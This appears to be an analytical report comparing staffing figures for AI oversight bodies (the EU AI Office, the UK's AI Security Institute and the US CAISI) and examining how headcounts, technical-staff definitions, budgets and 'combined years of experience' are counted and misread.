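According to the Commission official's figures, the two enforcement units had 72 people at the end of July 2026, and the rest of the office had 73. Using the total of 145 as the number of people enforcing the AI Act would therefore roughly double it. The split is approximate, because the innovation unit also supports the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision, and the compliance unit presumably spends some of its time on guidance as well as investigations. But these overlaps seem too small to bring the number of enforcers close to 145.

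A count of technical staff across the whole office would have the same fault. A robotics researcher who manages research grants is technical under most definitions but does not help test frontier models.

The office's total can also grow without anyone joining the enforcement side. This may have happened in 2025, when the Commission added a health unit, whether it hired new people or moved existing staff into the office. Over a longer period, though, most of the new staff seem to have joined the enforcement side. If Voss's figure of about 30 people working on the AI Act in December 2024 covers a similar group of staff, that side more than doubled by July 2026, while the rest of the office grew by about a third.

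The word "enforcement" can cover different groups of staff within a single article. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". In the same article, the official gave figures of 34 for the compliance unit and 38 for the safety unit. Touzet's number is close to the size of either unit, but only about half of their combined total.

### Over 40, 36 or 38 in the AI Safety unit

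Virkkunen said in June that the AI Safety unit had over 40 staff, while The Next Web reported 36 in July. Two days after that article, a Commission official gave a figure of 38, which narrows the gap. This is the best of the three figures for late July because its source and date are known and it came with totals for the other enforcement unit and the whole office.

The late-July figures nearly agree. The 34 people in compliance and 38 in safety add up to 72, one more than the 71 in Politis. If 34 of those 71 worked in compliance, 37 worked in safety. The safety unit therefore had 36, 37 or 38 people that week, depending on the source, and one arrival or departure could account for each difference of one. The larger gap between these figures and the 41 or more implied by "over 40" still needs explaining.

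The simplest explanation is that the figures are from different dates. Virkkunen's figure of 41 was at least a month old by the end of July, and a net loss of three people would bring it down to 38. At least two people left the office for the UK's AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn profiles cited by Transformer, but none of the reports mentions departures from the safety unit that summer. Any dip may have been brief, because the New York Times figure from late September was "about 40", according to Uuk's summary, though that could be 38 rounded up.

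Vacancies would explain the gap if Virkkunen had counted posts and the official had counted people. The Commission had failed to distinguish clearly between the two before, when 140 was still a planned figure. In June, however, Virkkunen said that the office "employs" these people, which is hard to read as including empty posts. Trainees could also explain a gap of this size if only one count included them, but no source mentions them.

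Secondees are a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two counts. In a budget document from November 2025, the Commission planned for 48 contract agents and secondees to do new enforcement work, five of them seconded national experts. If the safety unit had the same proportion, about four of its 41 people would be secondees, and leaving them out would give 37. This is suggestive at most, because the proportion comes from planned jobs and may not hold for the existing unit, and nobody has said that the two counts treated secondees differently.

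The sources confirm that the figures come from different months, but not that this caused the gap of three to five people. For most purposes the gap hardly matters, because it is about a tenth of the unit. Confusing the unit with the whole office is a much larger error, since it multiplies the number by almost four.

### The 38 new people

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". The story, which ABC News published as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), also called the office a new team, although it had existed for two years. A reader could easily conclude that 38 people were about to start work.

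They were almost certainly jobs that the Commission was still advertising. A day earlier Soares had reported that the Commission proposed 38 additional employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The advertisement, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimated about 40 openings for contract agents during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget fell short. Applications closed on 8 September, so nobody could have got one of these jobs by the end of July.

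The figure of 38 goes back to November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that gave the AI Office responsibility for many more AI systems. In the proposal's financial statement, available from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time equivalents (FTE). The office could find 15 by moving its own staff, and the other 38 would be new. Soares's article has the same number and the same wording, that the extra staff were needed to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks".

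| | Existing staff moved to the new work | New staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and temporary staff | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| External staff, such as contract agents and secondees | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total (FTE) | 15 | 38 | 53 |

Bertuzzi reported "another 53 people" earlier in November, before the proposal came out. That number matches the figure in the bottom right-hand corner of this table. The office may have wanted 53 new people at first and then settled for 38, or the report may have counted the whole staffing requirement as new hires. Only five of the 53 are in the Commission's table of authorised posts, and existing staff were to fill all five, so counting only authorised posts would give a different figure again.

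The statement divides the 48 external staff into 43 contract agents and five secondees, which doesn't quite fit the July advertisement for about 40 jobs, all for contract agents. If the ten existing external staff are all contract agents, as most of them clearly are, the 38 new people would be 33 contract agents and the five secondees. The Commission may have dropped the secondees, or it may also want to replace people who leave. Either way, "approximately 40" is less precise than 38, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

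The new staff were also late. The Commission had budgeted for six months of their pay in 2026, which implies that it hoped to have them from about mid-year. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The office therefore had the new responsibilities months before it could have the staff meant to handle them. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the following week, the European Commission reminded member states to give their own authorities adequate resources but gave no staff figure for the office.

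If all 38 arrive, join the two enforcement units and replace nobody, those units will grow from 72 people to 110. The Commission wrote in the financial statement that existing staff were sufficient only for the existing scope of supervision, so the extra people are at least partly for the added supervision work, not only for testing frontier models.

The Associated Press figure can also be misread because, on 30 July, 38 was both the number of people in the AI Safety unit and the number of additional staff proposed. The word "additional" suggests that the Associated Press meant the proposed staff, but the people about to begin using the new powers that weekend included the 38 already in the unit. Someone reading the two stories quickly could add the two figures together or assume that both refer to the same people.

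### "Technical backgrounds"

The closest thing to an official count of technical staff at the AI Office is Virkkunen's statement that most of the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has more than 40 staff, so a majority is at least 21 people. The true number could be almost twice that, and the statement does not cover the other five units.

Some people with a technical background may now work on policy, like the three former cybersecurity specialists in the invented team of twenty. People without one may now do technical work, such as a philosopher who has learned to evaluate models on the job.

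The emphasis on cybersecurity makes sense, since Piotr Müller's question followed the revelations about Mythos. Virkkunen also mentioned support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. Besides cyberattacks, the office has to watch for dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, large-scale manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. A unit whose technical staff come mainly from cybersecurity would be better prepared for cyberattacks than for these other dangers.

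In its July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission lists AI security, AI and machine-learning, and AI safety specialists as separate categories. The security specialists' skills include cybersecurity research and protecting a model's internal parameters from theft. The machine-learning specialists work on matters such as training large models, and the safety specialists evaluate models and study how they work internally. Virkkunen's answer doesn't break down the unit's staff by these categories.

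At least some of the unit's recruits come from AI research or the AI industry. Transformer reported that by autumn 2025 they included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AISI. Three recruits are too few to estimate how many machine-learning experts the unit has, but they make it unlikely that it consists only of security engineers and lawyers.

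The other official figure is the 27 "technology specialists" the Commission recruited for the office in 2024. These can't be added to the 21 or more people with technical backgrounds, because some of the 27 probably work in the AI Safety unit and would be counted twice. It is also not known how many of the 27 still work at the office.

"Technology specialist" is also a broad label. In the 2026 call it covers ten kinds of expert, including machine-learning researchers and software engineers but also project managers, auditors, social scientists who run surveys, and forecasters who study the economics of AI. The Commission may have used a narrower definition in 2024. If it didn't, some of the 27 could be unable to train or test a model.

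The 2026 call is for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission has not said how many of the roughly 40 jobs each group will get, so counting all 40 as technical staff would overstate the office's total. Job titles may not identify the technical hires later either, since the Commission states in the call that a person's eventual title and job description may differ from the profile they applied under.

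## Official figures for the UK, US and other safety institutes

Unlike the EU AI Office, the UK's AISI publishes a figure for its technical staff, currently "over 100", but its website doesn't explain who is included. There appears to be no official staff total for the US centre at NIST, so any total has to be estimated from budget documents and press reports.

### From 14 researchers to "over 100 technical staff"

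The earliest official UK figure comes from a minister's answer to a member of parliament who asked how many AI researchers worked at DSIT. The minister replied that the department had 14 in the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became AISI, and intended to hire more. The copy on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, is undated, but the answer almost certainly dates from the autumn of 2023. The minister wrote that the Prime Minister had launched the taskforce "in June" without giving a year, which points to 2023. The team was originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the OECD policy database's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and AISI replaced it in November.

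The minister was asked about the whole of DSIT but answered for only one team, so the answer excludes any AI researchers the department had elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, probably from early 2024, says the institute had "onboarded 23 new researchers" since October. Adding these to the original 14 gives 37, which may be close to the true number at the time. But this assumes that nobody had left and that all 14 had started before October. If the minister answered at the end of October, some people could be in both figures.

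In August 2025, AISI said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. These are the most useful UK figures because both come from the institute and refer to the same month. The technical share was about 36%, which is low for a body whose main work is testing models.

IFP, a US think tank, seems to have assumed a different staff mix at AISI when it estimated what CAISI should cost. It assumed six to ten technical people for each member of support staff and named AISI as a comparable organisation. At that ratio, AISI's 90 technical staff would need 9 to 15 support staff, leaving about 145 of its 250 people unaccounted for. Some work on policy, which IFP treats separately from support, but 145 is a lot of policy staff for an institute of that size. IFP may have used "technical" more broadly than AISI does, or the 250 may have included people on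 loan and others whom IFP would not have counted.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) now gives only a minimum for its technical staff on its website. Its "About" page, which names an interim director appointed in September 2025, lists "100+ technical staff". Its homepage has "over 100 technical staff" beside a study of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, so the figure was still in use that summer. DSIT's annual report has almost the same wording. The homepage also describes the institute as "scaling quickly", but a team of 90 needed only 11 more people to pass 100, and a minimum such as "over 100" or the AI Office's "more than 125" doesn't show how fast staff numbers are growing.

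The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), from about May, refers to the institute's "roughly 100 employees", which probably understates its total staff by more than half. If the figure were right, AISI would have lost about 150 people in nine months while telling applicants that it was growing. More likely, the reporter was given the number of technical staff and mistook it for the total.

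### Who AISI counts as technical

The "About" page comes closest to defining technical staff. It lists them on one line and the "policy, operations, and strategy teams" on the next, which suggests a title-based definition in which everyone outside those three teams is technical.

In an August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the colleagues who will work directly with the successful applicant as both "the team's researchers and engineers" and "your team's technical staff". AISI therefore treats research engineers as technical staff.

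It is less clear whether the programme manager counts as technical staff. The advertisement repeatedly describes technical staff as people the manager will work with and must earn the trust of, and it states that applicants need not be machine-learning researchers. This makes the job sound like one of the operations roles. But the post comes with a "technical allowance", which makes up roughly 40% to 50% of the salary, and AISI justifies the pay by saying that the role needs in-depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety. One of the interviews is also technical.

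AISI's payroll staff could easily count everyone who receives the allowance, including programme managers. A count based on the wording of the advertisement would leave them out. The choice could affect the published series, because reclassifying 11 programme managers would have been enough to take AISI from 90 technical staff to "over 100".

AISI probably counts biologists and social scientists as technical staff, although the evidence is indirect. It studies how AI could help people make biological weapons and how chatbots change political opinions, and the people who do this research don't obviously belong to policy, operations or strategy. The homepage includes "senior alumni" of the University of Oxford among the technical staff, and one of the institute's leaders from Oxford is its research director, Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist who has also worked at Google DeepMind.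 If AISI counts its social scientists in the same way, the "over 100" technical staff would include any psychologists who design persuasion experiments, even if they can't train a model. The number of machine-learning experts at AISI is therefore probably well below the number of technical staff.

### What NIST has published about the US centre

The US centre has changed its name twice since the spring of 2025, which makes its figures harder to find. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and stay within NIST, as NIST (2025) reported in a staff presentation. Some time between July and early October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’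 means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes. Nearly all the available figures date from before the second change and use the name CAISI. A search for "CAISI staff" can also return results for Canada's institute, which has the same initials.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's duties but gives no staff number. The closest official figures, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, cover all of NIST's AI work.

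| Fiscal year | Posts | FTE | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 81 | 67 | $51 million |
| 2026, enacted | 93 | 82 | $56 million |
| 2027, requested | 127 | 111 | $73 million |

CAISI accounts for only part of these totals. NIST puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million, about a fifth of the AI programme's, and does not say how many of the 93 posts are at CAISI.

In 2025 NIST had 81 AI posts but only 67 full-time equivalents, probably because some posts were vacant for all or part of the year. It also committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had received for AI. Slow hiring could explain this, but so could delays in spending on contracts and grants.

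The 34 additional posts in the 2027 request are all for CAISI. They amount to 25 FTE, because NIST assumed that a quarter of the time in new posts would be lost before people started. The budget lists these posts by job title, so an outsider can see how many would count as technical under different definitions.

| Kind of work | Job titles | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and evaluation | AI research scientist, AI evaluations scientist, research engineer/scientist, member of technical staff | 16 |
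| Other science, computing and security | Computer scientist, data scientist, IT specialist, physical scientist, senior cyber offense specialist | 12 |
| Standards | AI standards architect | 1 |
| Management and support | Program manager, management and program analyst, administrative/technical support | 5 |

Judging by title, 28 of the posts are technical, or 29 if the standards architect is included. That is more than 80%, against 36% at AISI, but the comparison would be unfair because these posts add to a centre that already has managers and administrators, and NIST has its own personnel, finance and purchasing departments. The number of machine-learning experts could be as low as 16, or a little higher if the computer and data scientists can also build or test models.

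The 34 posts were only a request, so they don't show the centre's actual size. According to IFP, the administration drew up the budget containing them before Anthropic released Mythos. NIST's own figures for the request also differ slightly. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows CAISI's budget rising to $28 million, while the submission gives $27 million. The extra million seems to come from measuring the increase against the 2026 budget before NIST adjusted it for inflation.

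### Estimates of CAISI's size

The most specific outside estimate comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, which puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratio is easy to reproduce, since AISI's £66 million a year was worth about $88 million and CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The article gives no figures or source for the staff ratio.

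The CAISI headcount implied by this ratio depends on which AISI figure the writer used. If it was the total of 250, CAISI had fewer than about 83 people, and if it was the "roughly 100" that appeared in the New York Times two months earlier, CAISI had fewer than about 33. The ratio may well be right, but readers can't use it to work out whether the US centre has 30 people or 80.

Budgets allow a rough check on headcount. NIST's AI programme costs about $610,000 per post, including equipment, contracts and grants. At that rate, CAISI's $11 million would support 18 posts. IFP put the full cost of each employee at about $350,000, which gives 31 people for $11 million, or 43 if the centre spent all of its $15 million on staff.

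The true number could lie outside the range of 18 to 43. CAISI may spend more than usual on computing power because it tests frontier models, which would leave less money for salaries. But it also takes on guest researchers and works with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Some of these people cost it little or nothing. Still, a staff of 80 looks unlikely unless other organisations pay many of them. If the range is right, the 34 new posts would nearly double the centre's staff, or more than double it.

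The number of staff has probably changed since the summer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff, but doesn't say how many. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Recruitment is also difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In March, NIST had asked an advisory committee how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

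It has also become harder to say who works at the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials, about a tenth of the centre's staff of about 30, to the White House. If they keep running the centre from there, they might be listed as White House staff, though a count of people doing the centre's work would still need to include them. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director, and a headcount could reasonably include that person under either body.

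### How an institute's form changes the count

AISI is the easiest of these bodies to count because it is a team inside a ministry, DSIT, which employs most of its staff and can list who belongs to it. The total may still leave out some of the people who support its work, since a ministry's lawyers and personnel officers can serve an institute without belonging to it. An independent institute of the same strength would have to hire its own, so its headcount would be higher.

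At NIST, the US standards agency, some people outside CAISI do similar work. In its March presentation, NIST (2026) divided the agency's AI activities between CAISI, the Information Technology Laboratory and a group that supplies AI tools to NIST's own staff. The laboratory evaluates generative AI and develops ways to measure the risks of AI systems. A count of CAISI staff leaves out the laboratory's researchers, some of whom might well work at AISI if they were in Britain. Counting everyone in NIST's AI programme would include them, but also people who work on standards or on detecting deepfakes.

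CAISI also chairs a taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. Its other members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Their experts evaluate models while remaining on their own agencies' payrolls, so CAISI's staff count understates how many people the government can call on for this work. NIST has also placed some AI work outside government. In December 2025 it announced two centres for AI in manufacturing and infrastructure security that the non-profit research organisation MITRE operates (MITRE, 2025). A count of staff at NIST's AI centres could therefore include MITRE employees, who are not civil servants.

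Several other countries set up their institutes inside existing organisations. Japan placed its institute in a government agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea placed its own in a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A host organisation can lend engineers for a single project, so the institute's headcount may change from month to month even if nobody joins or leaves the host.

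Singapore made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. University researchers often divide their time between projects and teaching, so FTE is a much better measure than headcount there. Doctoral students are also hard to count, because they may do much of the research without being employees.

France and India built their safety institutes as networks. The French institute brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science research institute, and has no separate legal status. Those bodies already include its experts in their own staff figures, so adding the institute's total would count the same people twice. India planned a central hub to share work among universities and other research partners. Counting only the hub's staff would give a small figure, while counting the whole network could include anyone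 at a partner institution with an AI safety project.

Grants produce the largest gap between the people an institute employs and the people it pays for. Canada's institute funds much of its research through CIFAR, a research charity, and the scientists remain employees of their universities. AISI also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, that money would pay for 150 years of work. AISI's own technical staff do less than that in a year if there are only slightly over 100 of them. AISI's staff figure should exclude these researchers because the institute can't assign them to test a new model at short notice. A government that counted everyone it funded could report a much larger number, and a reader comparing it with AISI's would have no reason to suspect that the two were counted differently.

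### The UK and US figures compared

| Body | Figure | Date | Boundary | Body's own definition of technical | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce | 14 researchers | Autumn 2023 | Taskforce only | None; "researchers" | Ministerial answer; date inferred |
| AISI | 23 new researchers | October 2023 to about early 2024 | Arrivals only | None; "researchers" | Official; not a total |
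| AISI | About 250 people, about 90 technical | August 2025 | Whole institute | None given | AISI's figures, reported by Transformer |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Mid-2026 | Technical staff only | None; listed apart from policy, operations and strategy | Official; a minimum |
| AISI | Roughly 100 employees | May 2026 | Whole institute, as worded | Not applicable | The New York Times; probably technical staff only |
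| NIST AI programme | 81 posts, 67 FTE | Fiscal year 2025 | CAISI and other AI work | None | Official budget |
| NIST AI programme | 93 posts, 82 FTE | Fiscal year 2026 | CAISI and other AI work | None | Official budget |
| CAISI | 34 additional posts, 25 FTE | Fiscal year 2027 | New posts only | None; job titles listed | Official request |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | July 2026 | Unclear | Not applicable | Transformer; no source given |
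| CAISI | 18 to 43 people | 2026 | Staff the budget could support | Not applicable | Rough calculation from budgets and assumed costs |

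## Years of experience and seniority as measures

A headcount gives a new graduate and a researcher with ten years' experience the same weight. In 2023 the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became AISI, tried to account for this difference by adding up its researchers' years of experience with advanced AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 150 at the end of October. The team's experience did grow, but the total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people it covered and what counted as experience.

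### From 3 years to 168

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) introduced combined years of experience as a measure in its first progress report, published on 7 September. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that DSIT had employed one frontier AI researcher in June, with three years of experience in the field, and that the team now had over 50 years of experience between them. "If this is our metric", he added, the government's capacity had grown by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks.

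In the second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a total of 150 years of experience and claimed to have "tripled the capacity" of its research team. Hogarth wrote that the first report had promised to track this total as a way of holding the team accountable. The first report made no such promise, and the closest it came was the sentence beginning with "if". The Taskforce did keep the measure for a while. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, published in February, Hogarth (2024) called the total "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) and said it had reached 168 years.

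Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it had two dozen researchers with "over 165 years of combined experience", dropping the word "frontier". In May, Hogarth's *Fourth progress report* for the institute (2024) gave a headcount of over 30 technical researchers but no total for years of experience. In November, *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, gave neither figure.

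| Date | Total years | Researchers | Mean years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not published | Unknown |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | 14, if the minister's figure covers the same people | 10.7 |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 9 February 2024 | Over 165 | About 24 | 6.9 |
| May 2024 | Not published | Over 30 | Unknown |

The institute doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped the measure. Slower growth may have been a reason, as the total rose by about 100 years in the seven weeks before 30 October but by only 18 in the three months after. But the total would still have been worth announcing in May, when 30 researchers at February's average of about seven years each would have had more than 200 years of experience between them. Perhaps headcount was an easier target to manage. Hogarth had already set a target in February of 50 to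 60 researchers by the end of the year.

### How many people had the 150 years

A team's total years of experience is its headcount multiplied by its members' mean experience, so the mean can't be calculated from the total alone. In autumn 2023 the Taskforce published only the total, which was 50 years in September and 150 in October. The only headcount from that period is the minister's undated answer that DSIT had 14 researchers in the Taskforce. With that headcount, the mean would be about 3.6 years using the September total and nearly 11 using the October total.

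The headcount of 14 researchers should be paired with the total of 150 years, based on the serial number of the parliamentary question about researchers, 203084. A question with a lower number dates from 13 October (UK Parliament, 2023), and one with a higher number dates from 20 October (*AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023, reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The question about researchers was therefore almost certainly asked between those dates, and the answer would normally have followed within days. The lower mean of 3.6 mixes an October headcount with a September total.

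A mean of nearly 11 years is surprisingly high, and the February figures make it look stranger. The 23 researchers in the third report appear to be the whole team, since the institute gave its size as two dozen that same week. Adding them to the earlier 14, to get 37, would count people twice. The team grew by nine people between October and February, but its total experience grew by only 18 years. The original 14 would have added three or four of those years just by staying. That leaves about a year and a half of experience for each additional researcher, which is very little for an institute that was recruiting experienced people from industry.

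Departures could explain part of this. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, went back to university work, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had previously led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, gave up a planned role as research director. Losing two senior people could easily lower the total by 20 years. The 150 years may also have included people the minister didn't count, such as academics who worked for the Taskforce part-time. If mean experience was the same in October as in February, 150 years would correspond to about 20 people, six more than the minister counted. A team of that size seems more plausible than one of 14 people averaging 11 years, though the published figures can't confirm it.

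### What "frontier" can mean

Frontier experience normally means time spent working on the most advanced AI models, usually at a company that develops them. Few people could have had 11 years of it by October 2023, because OpenAI was less than eight years old and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dated from 2017.

Hogarth described Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director in February 2024 after working at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as having "8 years in machine learning". If the October mean was right, the average member of the team had more years in frontier AI than Irving had in the whole field. Even February's mean of 7.3 is close to Irving's total. The Taskforce must have used a broad definition of frontier AI experience, which probably included most kinds of machine-learning research and perhaps doctoral study.

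The first report did not limit the team's 50 years of experience to AI companies. It names DeepMind and Microsoft among the researchers' former workplaces, but also two non-profits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and an academic centre. Others dropped the distinction between companies and other workplaces when they repeated the figure. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel called the 50 years "frontier-lab technical expertise", which a reader would take to mean time at companies like OpenAI.

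Suppose a researcher spent four years on a machine-learning doctorate, three years building image-recognition software for hospitals, two years at a company that trains frontier models and one year testing such models at a non-profit.

| Definition of relevant experience | Years |
|---|---|
| Time at a company that develops frontier models | 2 |
| Time working on frontier models for any employer | 3 |
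| Time in machine learning after the doctorate | 6 |
| All time in machine learning | 10 |

Twenty such people would have between 40 and 200 years of combined experience. The choice of definition could therefore change the total up to fivefold, which is more than the tripling the Taskforce announced in October.

The phrase "frontier AI" is still used without a definition. In June 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) introduced a panel of 60 outside experts with experience in "frontier AI" and several other fields, but did not report how many had worked on frontier models or for how long.

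### How the total changes when the team doesn't

A team's total years of experience can rise as time passes, even without hiring. If AISI's 90 technical staff of August 2025 had all stayed and nobody had joined, their total would have risen by 90 years within a year. This growth can hide a loss of staff. If the 90 had seven years each, their total would be 630. If ten of them then left, the total would fall to 560, but a year later the remaining 80 would have 640, so the institute could report more experience than before despite losing a ninth of its staff.

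The sum is also the same for one professor with 20 years in the field as for five engineers with four years each. Whether they are equally useful depends on the work. The professor may be better at judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but the five engineers can test several models in the same week and carry on if one resigns.

Measures of experience also count a year the same however long ago it was. The AI Safety Institute found that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Someone who tested models in 2021 may have learned methods that are still useful, but was working with systems that failed almost every question. Counting only the past five years of each person's experience would exclude older work, and a stable team would stop gaining years once everyone had reached five. But a researcher with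 6 years would then look the same as one with 20, making the count much less useful as a measure of seniority.

The measure was still reasonable for a very small team. When DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, the rise from 3 years of experience to over 50 showed the public a gain in expertise that a rise in DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants would not have shown. The Taskforce also could not increase the total by hiring people who knew nothing about AI. These advantages shrink as a team grows, because existing staff add more years to the total each year.

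### The case for a few leading scientists

Some people think that seniority matters more than headcount or total experience, because good researchers want to work with the best ones. Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, made this argument about the EU AI Office in around September 2024. They called talent the "number one bottleneck" and warned that the office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified lead scientific adviser, who would also influence hiring. Such a person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company and was unlikely to be working for the EU already, so they urged the Commission to look beyond existing EU staff.

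AISI's recruitment followed similar reasoning. Under the heading "Talent density is key", Hogarth named the institute's senior scientists and invited readers who wanted to work with them to apply. He also recalled that a potential recruit had doubted in July 2023 that the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

The team hired Irving only after it had hired 23 researchers. It grew by about nine in the three months before the announcement and by more than seven in the three and a half months after it. These figures show no sign of a surge, but they are very small, and Irving may have improved the quality of applicants without increasing the number of hires. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning professor, had also been there since the previous autumn, so the early recruits had at least one well-known scientist to join.

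The AI Office is closer to a test, because it went without senior scientific leadership for a long time. When it opened in June 2024, the only leading positions still vacant were the scientific adviser and the head of the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff (MLex, *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*), but found nobody suitable and widened the search (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up to external candidates*). It advertised the job in late 2024. In May 2025, less than three months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, an official told Euronews that recruitment was still under way. The adviser was supposed to concentrate on testing and evaluating those models, together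 with the safety unit.

The safety unit had no head for about 18 months, until December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy and that the adviser's post was still empty. That post later went to an Oxford professor, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

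Transformer reported that the safety unit still hired researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI during these vacancies. The lack of a leading scientist may have put others off, but nobody knows how many. These hires weaken Petropoulos and Reddel's argument. A well-known scientist probably helps with recruitment, but an office can build a technical team without one.

Headcount and total experience are poor indicators of a leadership vacancy, such as the one that Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) described at the US centre. Losing a director reduces a headcount of about 30 by one, the same as losing a junior engineer.

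### Why mid-level staff matter too

A few eminent scientists can't do all the work of an oversight body. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had 165 years of combined experience but acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. Its methods were labour-intensive. Staff wrote question sets, ran studies in which volunteers attempted tasks with and without AI, and brought in specialists to try to break models' safeguards. Ilott and Leung wrote that building the institute's tests had taken thousands of hours. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year.

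Enforcement adds work that being an eminent scientist does little to speed up. When the AI Office demands documents from a developer, investigators have to read them, compare them with the law and keep a record that will stand up in court. Petropoulos and Reddel accepted part of this point when they wrote that the office would need experience "at all levels, from scientific advisors to policy officers".

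An oversight body with engineers but no famous research directors would be better placed to test its first few models than one with three such directors and no engineers. Over several years the advantage is less clear, because someone has to notice when the tests have stopped being useful.

### Other ways to measure seniority

Personnel files, CVs and publication databases offer several alternatives to adding up years.

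| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Responsibility and pay | Ranks managers above specialists; scales differ between governments |
| Doctorate | Training in research | Says nothing about engineering skill, and the subject may be irrelevant |
| Publications | Research that others can inspect | Misses engineers and confidential work |
| Former employer | Likely contact with frontier models | Includes people who did other jobs there |
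| Median years | Experience of a typical team member | Still needs a definition of experience |

These measures can give different results for the same person. Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's only AI researcher in June 2023, had paused a PhD to join the government, so a count of doctorates would have been zero. Hogarth later gave Rajkumar's position as AI policy adviser to the Secretary of State, so a count by job title might also have missed Rajkumar.

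Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, would score well on nearly every measure, with a doctorate and a previous job at OpenAI. Both were in AI governance, so neither shows that Leung can train a model, although AISI evidently judged Leung able to run its technical work. Delescluse has a senior grade and 20 years of experience, which would add 20 years to a total of "combined experience" but probably nothing to a total of frontier experience.

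Publication counts also depend on whose papers are included. In October 2023 the Taskforce wrote that its "research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences. It had 11 partner organisations by then, so its own researchers may have written only a small share of those papers. Some of the best work by AISI's staff may never be published, because AISI keeps the details of its testing methods confidential.

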